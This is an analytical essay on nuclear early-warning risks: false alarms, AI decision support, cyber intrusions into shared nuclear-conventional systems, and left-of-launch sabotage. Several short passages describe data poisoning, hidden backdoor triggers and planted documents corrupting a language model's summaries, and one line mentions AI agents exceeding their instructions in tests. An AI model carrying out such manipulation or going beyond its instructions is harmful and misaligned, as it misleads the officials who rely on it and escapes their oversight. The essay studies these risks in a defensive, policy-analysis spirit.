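If corrupted information is common, a leader who ignores it will think an attack is 71% likely when the evidence supports only 9%. In the 100,000 hypothetical moments, that leader would mistake 1,039 false alarms for probable attacks.

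A leader who allows for common corruption makes the opposite mistake, judging each of the 100 real attacks to be probably false because they produce the same two reports as the forgeries. The calculation is correct, but a leader can't use it to determine which of the 1,139 moments they are facing.

An attacker could exploit that caution without forging any missile tracks, by letting the victim discover signs of an intrusion shortly before a real strike. The victim might then discount a true warning. A broader loss of trust could have a similar effect. Frank Bradley, a US special operations leader, said in August that people with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One (2026). He added that AI fakes made by his own staff would probably have fooled anyone who didn't know they were fake.

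However, 9% is nearly 90 times the chance the leader started with. It would justify moving the leader to safety, telephoning the radar sites directly and trying to reach the other government. Whether it would justify launching depends on how bad each mistake would be. For instance, if launching at a false alarm is nine times as bad as holding fire during a real attack, launching makes sense only when the chance of an attack is above 90%. Even two independent reports do not meet that threshold. A state whose submarines could retaliate afterward can set the threshold higher, while one that fears losing its forces may be tempted to lower it.

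### Petrov and the value of context

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning center, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket engines.

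Petrov used knowledge that was not in the satellite data. In terms of Bayes' rule, he judged that a real attack would almost never look like the one the satellites reported.

But his alarm came from a fault, and a fault can produce an implausible pattern, such as a nuclear attack that opens with only five missiles. A forger who understood how officers think would fake a large attack and might try to fake the radar confirmation too. Context therefore protects better against accidents than against a well-informed enemy, although the enemy would still have to explain away the other evidence, including a quiet political situation and bombers that had not left their bases.

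In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be a false alarm. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, argues that the warning systems states are now building leave less room for such judgment, because they are faster and harder to understand, and present their results with more certainty. It makes this claim about all nine nuclear-armed states, but the public evidence on most of them isn't enough to support it.

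### When software prepares the evidence

AI could also help with Petrov's problem. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could detect unusual sensor readings that point to broken equipment, or compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile.

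Such tools help much more against faults than against forgeries. If better software cut each source's false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5%, the probability of an attack after two independent reports would rise from 71% to about 98%. If there were also a 1% chance that someone had forged both reports, the same software would raise the probability only from 8.8% to 9.1%.

An enemy can also attack the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes several ways. An attacker can alter a model's training data (data poisoning). Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can make a model misread it. A model can also contain a hidden trigger that makes it behave harmfully.

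It is less clear how far nuclear forces already depend on such models. Participants in the workshop that the Federation of American Scientists summarized agreed that AI is already part of early warning and signals processing, whereas Shanahan sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to build AI directly into its command systems. The two accounts differ partly in how they define AI. The workshop participants included older rule-based software, such as software that merges warning data from several command centers, and found no clear sign that the United States was considering generative AI for these tasks.

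Tools outside the nuclear system may be easier for an attacker to reach. An analyst might ask a language model to summarize intelligence on a rival's missile units. An attacker who could influence the model, or plant false documents among its sources, might cause the summary to include a false claim or omit a crucial doubt. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know that AI shaped the information they receive. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. If several agencies used the same tool on the same documents, their agreement would be little stronger as evidence than a single report, but without disclosure a leader would not know to discount it.

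No enemy is publicly known to have manipulated a summary in this way, but an honest error has spread in much the same way. The CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other report.

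Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials went back to the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and writes that it could have led to human extinction. That overstates the case, since boarding a cargo ship would have been many steps short of a nuclear exchange. The episode is better evidence of how easily one bad answer can pass for checked intelligence. Officials averted the boarding by returning to the original material, but a leader with under ten minutes might not have time to order that check.

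People sometimes distrust advice from machines. "Black Box Warfare", an experimental study (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*), tested a replica of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They tended to distrust its advice, especially when a strike might cause many unintended casualties, but distrusted it less when it explained its recommendations. The study concerned targeting, so it doesn't show how officers would treat an attack warning, but it is evidence against Dumbacher's assumption that advisers will defer to AI. It also suggests that explanations could be a risk, because a manipulated tool could supply a persuasive one.

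### Too much to weigh

Accurate information can also mislead if there is too much of it. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, a 2026 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without launching anything, recommending a strike or meaning any harm. They worry that warnings, images and interpretations now arrive faster than people can absorb them. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for something worse.

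A variation on the earlier calculation supports them. Suppose a leader's staff follow 50 independent sources, each with the same 2% false-alarm rate. When there is no attack, the chance that at least two sources raise false alarms at the same time is about 26%. Two alarms out of 50 are weak evidence, because the other 48 sources raised no alarm. But staff in a hurry will probably pass on the two alarms without mentioning the other 48 sources, and the leader may then treat them as the two independent reports that justified the 71% figure.

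Slovic and Lin also doubt that better information would be enough. They cite a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6% among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin use the term "psychic numbing" for this failure to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths.

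When the respondents later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40% because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

The experiment is only indirect evidence of how a president would respond to a missile warning. Its participants were ordinary adults deciding whether to start a nuclear attack, with no sign of incoming missiles, and it did not test AI or information overload. But all the participants had accurate casualty figures, and changing the list of options changed their answers. Someone who manipulated the software that drew up such a list could influence a decision without falsifying any facts.

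## When nuclear and conventional forces share the same systems

A leader can have accurate information about an attack and still misjudge its purpose, especially if the target serves both nuclear and conventional forces.

### The forms of entanglement

*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) defines entanglement as all interactions between the nuclear and non-nuclear domains and describes four forms of it.

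Some warning and communication equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites and radars monitor for nuclear attacks, but they also trigger defenses against conventional missiles. Russian warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites.

Dual-capable weapons can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either, so an opponent who sees one being moved can't tell how it is armed.

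Nuclear and conventional forces can also share bases. Some American and Russian ports host submarines with and without nuclear weapons, and some Chinese missile bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades. An attack on one type of force could hit the other by mistake.

A conventional war can also threaten nuclear forces that share no systems with conventional forces. Precision missiles, anti-satellite weapons and perhaps cyberattacks could damage nuclear weapons or NC3 directly. China and Russia worry that the United States could destroy many of their nuclear weapons this way and shoot down the rest with missile defenses.

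Peczeli and Bahney (2021) point out that nuclear and conventional systems were already entangled during the Cold War. But Acton's *For Better or for Worse* (2019) argues that the danger to command systems is growing because non-nuclear weapons can reach them more easily, the United States depends more on shared systems, and cost-cutting has left it with fewer backups. China, Russia and the United States are also developing plans to attack such systems in a conventional war. In *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), Acton counted just six American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack and four that would carry messages to nuclear forces once older systems had been retired, with a handful of ground stations and aircraft as backup.

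### How a conventional attack could look nuclear

If American defenses in Asia kept shooting down China's conventional missiles with help from early-warning satellites, China would have a good military reason to attack the satellites. The attack would also weaken America's ability to detect a nuclear launch, and nobody in Washington could observe China's motive. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways such a war could turn nuclear.

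In the first, which he calls "misinterpreted warning", American leaders take the attack on the satellites as preparation for a nuclear strike. The mistake would be understandable, because an enemy planning a limited nuclear strike on the United States would also want to disable American missile defenses.

The "damage-limitation window" can cause escalation even if nobody expects a nuclear strike soon. Damage limitation combines missile defense with counterforce, meaning attacks to destroy or disable an opponent's nuclear forces or their command system. The United States openly plans for it, and finding mobile missiles requires excellent sensors and communications. If an enemy is destroying those systems, American leaders may fear that they will lose the option before the war turns nuclear, and act while they still can. Acton later added a preface saying he doesn't think such operations would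 succeed against China or Russia. He argues that leaders might still be reluctant to give them up, partly because they may not understand how poor the chances are.

Acton's remaining mechanism is crisis instability. It mainly concerns American attacks on China or Russia, because both countries fear for the survival of their nuclear forces, while the United States currently does not. A strike on a shared radar might look like the start of a disarming attack. American forces hunting attack submarines might seem to be after missile submarines. They might also destroy nuclear missiles they mistook for conventional ones.

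Acton and colleagues think Russia might respond by dispersing its mobile missiles or threatening nuclear use. In an extreme case, it might carry out a limited nuclear strike to frighten the United States into stopping. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but if it dispersed its missiles to protect them, American officials might think it was about to break that promise.

The early steps of this argument are the strongest, because all three countries appear to plan attacks on shared systems and have ordinary military reasons to carry them out. The step from alarm to nuclear use is much less certain. Acton and colleagues mostly expect threats, alerts or further conventional strikes, which would worsen the crisis without ending in a nuclear launch.

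### Spying that looks like an attack

Hackers could cause the same alarm without intending to damage anything. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes three ways an intrusion could go wrong. The victim could mistake spying for an attack, the code could spread from a conventional network to a nuclear one, or the victim could blame the wrong country.

Lindsay explains that spies and saboteurs use the same methods to get into a system. Acton adds that specialists need time to work out what an intruder's program can do, and leaders in a crisis may have to decide before the specialists finish. Even if the program were proven only to collect data, the intruder could use the same weakness again for something more destructive until someone found and fixed it.

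Spying alone can also frighten a state, because stolen data might reveal where its mobile missiles are hidden and help an enemy destroy them. Acton notes that a state that finds an intruder in its network knows at least some of its defenses have failed, whereas it usually can't tell whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite.

Few nuclear networks are completely separate from conventional ones, so code can spread between them by accident. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has dual-capable weapons, which may connect the two kinds of network. AI agents that go beyond their instructions, as some have done in tests, would add to this risk.

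A victim with several enemies may also have trouble identifying the intruder. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States found that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, recalled that the government assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

If leaders believe that an enemy could hide an intrusion perfectly, they may suspect one whenever equipment fails, even if investigators find no malicious code. Operators might encourage the suspicion to avoid blame for poor maintenance.

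Researchers disagree about how serious these dangers are. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of American and Chinese practice, concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis between the two countries "cannot be dismissed". *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* counters that decades of research have found that digital conflict typically does not lead to escalation. That is a good reason to doubt that any given discovery of malware will lead to war. But none of those conflicts took place during a large war between nuclear powers, so they offer little evidence about the effects of an intrusion into nuclear warning systems during one.

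### Malware in a ground station

Suppose the United States and China have been fighting a conventional war over Taiwan for ten days. At an American ground station that receives data from early-warning satellites, technicians find a program that nobody recognizes. The station helps regional defenses intercept Chinese conventional missiles, and it also provides warning of nuclear attack.

Chinese spies might have planted the program to learn what the satellites can see. The Chinese military might want to switch off the missile defenses before its next conventional attack, or switch off the satellites before a nuclear attack. The program might have spread from another network. It might also belong to Russia or North Korea, which have their own reasons to break into American nuclear systems. It could have been there for years.

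| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows | A foreign program is in a station that serves both missile defense and nuclear warning | Whether its own hackers planted the program and why, but perhaps not that the station handles nuclear warning |
| What it fears | The program will blind the satellites just before a nuclear strike | The United States is preparing to use nuclear weapons and has found a pretext |
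| What it can prove quickly | That the program exists, and perhaps that data has left the station | Almost nothing |

The hardest part of the problem is that China could not prove its innocence. If it had nothing to do with the program, it could only deny responsibility. If it had planted the program to spy, it could prove this only by admitting the intrusion and handing over its tools, and American officials would still wonder what else it had hidden. A hotline would help China deliver its explanation but would not make it more believable.

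Waiting would also be risky for Washington. Shutting the station down for cleaning could reduce the coverage everyone is worried about, but if it stays in operation, officers have to use data they no longer trust. Other stations and the radars would help, but the military might also put bombers on alert as a precaution. Chinese leaders who knew nothing about the program would see the bombers without knowing the reason for the alert.

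In peacetime, analysts could look for other signs of a nuclear strike, such as missile units leaving their bases or leaders moving to shelters. In a war, China would probably be doing some of these things anyway to protect itself from conventional attack, so analysts would lack the quiet background that helped Petrov recognize a false alarm.

Technicians who found the same program in a Chinese station would have more reason to fear an attempt to disarm their country, because China has a smaller arsenal than the United States and knows that the United States plans for damage limitation. Acton quotes two Chinese scholars who report "an acute awareness" among their colleagues that hackers might get into the country's nuclear command system. Russian experts are divided. Three think Russia's nuclear command system is probably safe from cyberattack because it is isolated, but they consider the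 radio links to Russia's warning satellites more vulnerable.

AI could shorten one part of the crisis, because models that are good at finding flaws could probably also help technicians work out what the program does. They would be less useful for determining what its owner planned to do next.

### What governments say they would do

In its *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, the U.S. Department of Defense said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include non-nuclear attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. In a 2018 article on the review, Acton wrote that, to his knowledge, the United States had never made such an explicit threat before. He thought the threat was disproportionate because an attack on a satellite would almost certainly kill nobody, while a nuclear response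 could start a war that killed tens or hundreds of millions. If an enemy attacked despite the threat, the president would have to back down or risk that war.

The Biden administration removed the explicit reference but kept the option. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* said only that nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", without specifying whether these include attacks on NC3. It also rejected a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, on the grounds that rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage.

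The second Trump administration has not published its own posture review. In March, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators that the declaratory policy of the first Trump term had been "very good" (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). In August, Colby and the head of Strategic Command said that the policy would not change (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). Neither remark establishes whether the 2018 wording about command systems is back in force. The United States has kept open the possibility of a nuclear response, but an enemy can't be sure which attacks might bring one. A review now under way may not make this clearer, since the Pentagon will not release it to the public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026).

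Russia's nuclear doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, is more explicit. One condition it lists for possible nuclear use is an enemy action against critical state or military sites that would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The Russian word for "action" here, *vozdeistvie*, is broad enough to include a cyberattack.

China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first rules out, on paper, a nuclear response to a conventional or cyber attack on its command system. Acton and colleagues write that almost all Chinese analysts trust the promise, while foreign officials doubt that China would keep it if its nuclear forces came under conventional attack.

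China's new warning system could matter more than its no-first-use promise. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2025 Pentagon report that China already uses several large radars and infrared satellites to detect missiles. A state that plans to launch on warning has more to fear from losing a warning satellite than one that plans to ride out an attack, which can manage without the satellite for a while. A state that plans to launch on warning could also respond to a false warning without believing that it was breaking a no-first-use promise.

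### How civilian satellites become involved

About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's military used the network. The attack also cut off internet users elsewhere in Europe, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines.

The Viasat attack shows how an operation meant to help in a conventional war can spread to countries that aren't fighting, including nuclear-armed ones and their allies, although the network is not known to have carried nuclear orders. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia on May 10, almost eleven weeks after the attack. Their intelligence agencies may have been confident much earlier, but a president deciding what to do about a compromised warning system would not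 have weeks. No NATO government treated the damage on its territory as an act of war, which is also evidence of restraint.

Military use of commercial satellites has grown since then. Ukrainian forces came to depend on Starlink, run by the American company SpaceX, and the US military also buys communications from commercial operators. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that Western commercial satellites used in the war could become legitimate targets for retaliation. If Russia attacked such a network, American officials would want to know which military messages had stopped getting through, but the company might not know.

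Chatham House notes that nuclear and conventional operations both rely on satellite navigation for timing and weapon guidance, and that civilian infrastructure needs the same signals. American GPS satellites also carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Chatham House thinks it is almost impossible to guarantee that a cyberattack on a shared system would comply with these rules.

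In his article on the 2018 review, Acton proposed making nuclear warning more resilient by placing perhaps 20 or 30 small sensors on satellites that serve other purposes, some of them possibly civilian. An enemy would find such a system much harder to blind, but an attack on an ordinary communications satellite might then destroy part of the warning system too.

### When sharing deters an attack

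Some analysts think entanglement makes nuclear war less likely. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, argue that an enemy who fears nuclear escalation has a reason to leave shared systems alone. Dual-capable weapons also give an enemy more targets to destroy in a disarming strike. China may place nuclear and conventional missiles together on purpose. Acton and colleagues, who worry much more about entanglement, agree that China may want to keep its forces together because separating them could make the conventional ones easier to attack.

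The historical evidence in Kroenig and Massa's paper is strongest for dual-capable weapons. Soviet pilots fought American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons during the Korean War, and India bombed Pakistani troops with nuclear-capable Mirage 2000 aircraft in 1999. Neither episode led to nuclear use. Kroenig and Massa calculate that a bomber flying at 1,000 kilometers an hour, detected 100 kilometers away, would arrive in about six minutes. The country under attack would probably not have time to identify the bomber, consult its leaders and launch.

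None of this is much evidence about the loss of a warning system. The closest case is the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led bombing wrecked Iraq's command network and Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and it faced nuclear-armed opponents who had hinted at nuclear retaliation. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that nobody has carried out a comparable attack on a nuclear-armed state.

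Chatham House's *Entanglement of Conventional and Nuclear Command and Control* objects to Acton's argument on different grounds. It argues that escalation is a choice and that his hypothetical cases leave leaders little room to choose something else. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats nuclear use as automatic, but it doesn't show that leaders would choose well with a failing warning system and little time.

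Kroenig and Massa's case also contains a tension. They argue that leaders would almost never respond with nuclear weapons to an attack on shared systems, so they doubt that the American threat of 2018 is credible. But if attackers also think a nuclear response is so unlikely, sharing will not deter them. Kroenig and Massa accept that sharing deters only as far as leaders believe in the danger of escalation.

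Sharing systems may therefore make attacks rarer, but it makes each attack more dangerous. As a made-up example, suppose that with separate systems, an enemy would attack the conventional satellites in 50% of wars, and 1% of those attacks would lead to nuclear use. The risk of nuclear use from these attacks is then 0.5% per war. Now suppose that the same satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Fear of escalation reduces attacks to 20% of wars, but 5% of the attacks lead to nuclear use, so the risk doubles to 1%. At that 5% rate, sharing would reduce the risk only if it cut attacks to fewer than 10% of wars.

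Deterrence is most likely to work when the attacker knows a system has a nuclear role, expects the victim to notice the attack, and can manage without attacking. Anyone planning to destroy an American early-warning satellite would know what it does, because the United States says so openly, and would expect the United States to notice. Such an attacker would probably hold back while the war was going well, but might decide the risk was worth taking if it was losing because of American missile defenses.

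Hacking a ground station is much harder to deter than a missile attack on a satellite. Intruders who mean only to spy do not expect the victim to notice, and they may not see their work as an attack or even know that the station has a nuclear role. Sharing systems therefore probably protects satellites from missiles better than it protects ground stations from hackers. AI is likely to widen that difference by making intrusions cheaper.

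## Disabling missiles before launch

Some intruders in a nuclear network would want to disable the missiles, not just gather information about them. The military calls stopping a missile before its owner fires it, by cyber, electronic or physical means, "left of launch", because events before the launch lie to its left on a timeline. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Realistic Expectations for Golden Dome by 2028* defines the term as striking a missile that is still stationary, which would include bombing it. The Washington Times (2026) notes that the term often refers to cyberattacks in particular.

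### Sabotage, failed tests and crisis attacks

Supply-chain sabotage starts earliest, with a saboteur planting a flaw in a component, material or piece of software before the missile's builders install it. The missile might then fail in its first test, or the flaw might lie dormant until a war.

Interfering with missile tests affects weapons that are still in development and carry no nuclear warheads, so the owner loses time and data but keeps its existing deterrent. The resulting failure also looks much like an ordinary accident, which makes a violent response less likely.

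Disabling armed missiles in a crisis, or the links that carry orders to them, is far more dangerous because it could leave the owner unable to retaliate. Supporters call this missile defense because it protects cities from the same warheads an interceptor would, while critics call it counterforce. An interceptor is used only after the enemy has fired, whereas disabling a missile on the ground relies on a prediction that the enemy will fire. The same ability would also be very useful to a country that wanted to strike first without facing retaliation.

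Long (2017) sorts the targets of offensive cyber operations into countervalue targets, such as factories and financial systems, and counterforce targets. Missiles are counterforce targets. People who call disabling them before launch "counterforce" and people who call it "missile defense" can both be right, because the first term describes the target and the second describes the purpose. But the missiles' owner can see only what was attacked and has to guess why.

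### The campaign against North Korea's tests

The best-known evidence of such an operation is a New York Times investigation from March 2017, reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News as *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017). It reported that in 2014 President Obama ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic strikes on North Korea's missile program, hoping to sabotage test launches in their opening seconds, which is just after launch rather than before it. Soon afterward many of the country's rockets exploded, veered off course or fell into the sea. Advocates of the campaign believed it had delayed North Korea's ability to threaten American cities by several years.

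According to AFP's *Obama launched cyberwar to sabotage NKorea missile program* (2017), the reporters relied on interviews with officials from two administrations and on "extensive but obscure public records". SC Media reports that the Pentagon had already publicly announced a "left of launch" program after North Korea's nuclear test in 2013, and that General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it would use "cyberwarfare, directed energy and electronic attack". In *Cyber-Ops and North Korean Missile Systems*, the legal scholar Waxman (2017) treated the article as a disclosure of real operations.

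There is good evidence that the United States tried to disable North Korean missiles before launch, but it is much less clear that this caused the failures. Skeptics told the Times that incompetence and other factors were at least as likely to be the cause, and North Korea had recently launched three missiles successfully.

The failures alone can't show whether sabotage caused them, because nobody outside North Korea knows how often its missiles would have failed anyway. Suppose a new type fails seven of its eight tests. If such missiles normally fail half the time, the chance of seven or more failures is about 3.5%, and sabotage would be a reasonable suspicion. If they normally fail 70% of the time, the chance is about 26%, and bad luck would explain the result well enough. A recovered component with a planted flaw, or a document tying an operation to a particular test, would be better evidence,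 but the published accounts include neither.

Whatever its effects, the campaign did not stop North Korea's missile program. The Times concluded that the United States still could not effectively counter the country's missiles. The Irish Times' *America’s secret ‘cyberwar’ against North Korean missiles*, another reprint, describes the threat as far more resilient than many experts had thought. North Korea tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile in July 2017, four months after the story appeared.

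### Golden Dome and South Korea

The United States has since made left of launch part of its declared missile defense policy. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a multilayered missile defense system, now called Golden Dome. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) reports that Congress identified nearly $24 billion to begin work on it in the 2026 fiscal year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system's architects were told to consider left-of-launch interception. The Washington Times reported that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, later told a public hearing that its weapons would include left-of-launch attacks as well as interceptors and directed energy. He declined to give many details.

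That establishes that Golden Dome has a left-of-launch part, but not which missiles it would target, when it would act or who would authorize it. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026) says the first phase concentrates on deterring a limited attack by a "rogue nation" and a strike meant to kill American leaders. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the same two aims. The larger plan is more ambitious. Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of space policy, called the system a comprehensive defense at a House hearing in April, according to the Department of War (2026). If left-of-launch attacks were also meant for Russian or Chinese missiles, both countries would see them as a threat to their second-strike capability.

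For more than a decade, South Korea has openly planned to strike North Korean missiles if a launch looks imminent, under a strategy called Kill Chain. The public version is mostly about conventional strikes, and much less is known about any cyber component. American plans also depend on South Korea and other allies. A speaker in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* pointed out that left-of-launch options rely on the access, bases and overflight rights they provide. If the United States disabled North Korean missiles, South Korea would be among the first places any surviving missiles might hit.

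### Canopy Wing

A Cold War program called Canopy Wing gives an idea of what an attack on a major power's command links might involve. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) describes it from classified American documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, allegedly from a source in NATO. The plans included microscopic carbon fibers to short-circuit equipment, precision weapons against command bunkers, and electronic blocking of Soviet communications just before an attack to make a counterattack impossible. They also included computer-simulated voices to replace real commands with false ones, including those to the Soviet submarine fleet. If the documents are genuine, American planners were considering something like deepfaked orders before the Soviet Union collapsed.

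The details of Canopy Wing come through a hostile intelligence service, and Gartzke and Lindsay call them "purported". Two other sources provide some corroboration. Rijmenants (2020), a blogger, lists Canopy Wing among the secrets that James Hall, a US Army warrant officer, sold to the KGB and East Germany. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that Hall had rendered useless a program that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and was designed to exploit weak links in Soviet communications. The newspaper did not name the program, but its description fits Canopy Wing.

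Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have planned to disable the Soviet network without also planning to destroy Soviet nuclear forces. The opponent would eventually restore its network, expect an attack and hurry to prepare its weapons. The repairs would also make much of the attacker's intelligence obsolete. The attacker would therefore get only one chance to disable the network, and would be under pressure to follow with a massive strike.

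Anyone who hopes to use left of launch as a limited measure faces a serious problem, because disabling missiles for an hour only delays their possible use by an hour. Whoever ordered the attack must then decide whether to bomb the missiles, negotiate with a frightened opponent or let the missiles come back into service.

### Why a secret advantage can lead to war

Hall's betrayal also shows how fragile these capabilities are, since a program worth hundreds of millions of dollars can become useless once the victim learns of it. Within weeks of Stuxnet's discovery, engineers had patched the flaws it used. Gartzke and Lindsay build their theory on the contrast with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because knowing about them didn't help anyone stop them. Each superpower could see roughly how much damage a war would do, so they tended to agree about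 when to back down.

This causes the "cyber commitment problem", in which a secret advantage leaves neither side with a reason to back down.

Two states, A and B, are quarreling over a prize worth 100. Each would lose 20 in a war, and the winner would take the whole prize. A believes the odds are even, but B has a hidden exploit that raises its chance of winning to 80%.

| | What A believes | What is true |
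|---|---|---|
| B's chance of winning | 50% | 80% |
| What war is worth to B | 50 − 20 = 30 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| What war is worth to A | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Shares for B that both would prefer to war | 30 to 70 | 60 to 100 |

A offers B 30, the smallest share it thinks B would accept. B refuses because fighting is worth 60 to it. Yet a peaceful division would leave both better off. If A knew about the exploit, it would give B 60 and keep 40, because it would get nothing from war.

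B can't solve the problem by revealing the exploit. To convince A, it would have to give enough detail for A to find the weakness and repair it. The odds would then return to even, war would again be worth only 30 to B, and A would have no reason to offer more. If B only hinted at a secret weapon, A would probably ignore the hint, because B could say the same thing without having an exploit. Even if A agreed to 60 while the exploit still worked, it could repair its network afterward and go back on the deal.

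The example depends on A making a single final offer. If B instead demanded 60 and refused to accept less, A might eventually agree, because it would keep 40 and expects only 30 from war. A would still be tempted to hold out in case B was bluffing. A deal becomes impossible however the two sides bargain only if the exploit raises B's chance of winning above 90%. War is then worth more than 70 to B, which is the most A would concede while it believes the odds are even.

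Losses in a nuclear war would also be far greater than 20. If both sides expected to lose 1,000, each would give up the entire prize to avoid war, whatever its odds of winning. A hidden exploit is dangerous here because it might reduce the expected losses for B alone. If B thinks A's missiles won't launch, B may see war as acceptable, while A still assumes that B is terrified of retaliation and will back down. Each then has a reason to hold out until the other gives in.

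Gartzke and Lindsay also consider what happens when the victim discovers the intrusion, or thinks it has. Their table of outcomes, slightly reworded, covers a crisis in which each side tries to make the other back down.

| | Nobody has got in | An attacker has got in |
|---|---|---|
| The victim detects nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war, because the sides misjudge their strength |
| The victim detects an intrusion it can't repair | The rival can bluff, or the victim may use its weapons before it loses them | The attacker can extract concessions, or the victim may use its weapons before it loses them |
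| The victim detects an intrusion and repairs it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

An intrusion the victim can't repair in time is the main exception to the rule about secrecy. A device hidden in hardware that technicians can't reach quickly could still serve as a threat after the victim learned of it, but only briefly.

An ally that relies on another country's nuclear forces for protection might take risks it would avoid if it knew that someone had disabled part of those forces. If the protecting country has a secret ability to disable an adversary's missiles, its confidence may alarm allies who don't know the reason for it.

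No war has tested the theory. Gartzke and Lindsay call the risk of nuclear war "miniscule" and think these operations raise it only slightly, but they consider even a slight increase serious because a nuclear war would be so destructive. They also assume that each side can see the other's nuclear forces, which fits North Korea poorly. Outsiders have never known exactly how many North Korean weapons work, so the two sides could misjudge each other even without hacking.

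Publicity has also given Kim Jong Un reason, since at least 2017, to suspect that his missiles might fail. That makes him less likely to be overconfident in the way the theory predicts, but it gives him a reason to make sure someone else can launch if he can't.

### Stopping a strike or provoking one

The case for disabling missiles before launch, known as "left of launch", is that it could save a great many lives. The Atlantic Council argues that North Korea or Iran "might not be deterrable in the classic sense". If a leader has decided to fire, a hack that keeps the missile on the ground is better than relying on an interceptor to hit it, and probably kills fewer people than bombing the launcher.

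Sabotage before launch would also help interceptors. If an enemy fires ten missiles and the defense has an independent 80% chance of stopping each one, the chance that none gets through is about 11%. If sabotage has disabled five of the ten, the chance rises to about 33%. This is a large improvement and would spare one target on average, but there would still be about a two-in-three chance that at least one missile lands. A president would therefore have little reason to feel safe enough to start a war.

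The benefit also depends on timing. Disabling a missile whose crew has a launch order prevents a strike, but disabling one that nobody meant to fire has no benefit and might convince its owner that an attack has begun. From outside, a missile on its way to a launch position looks much the same whether its crew intends to fire, train or hide.

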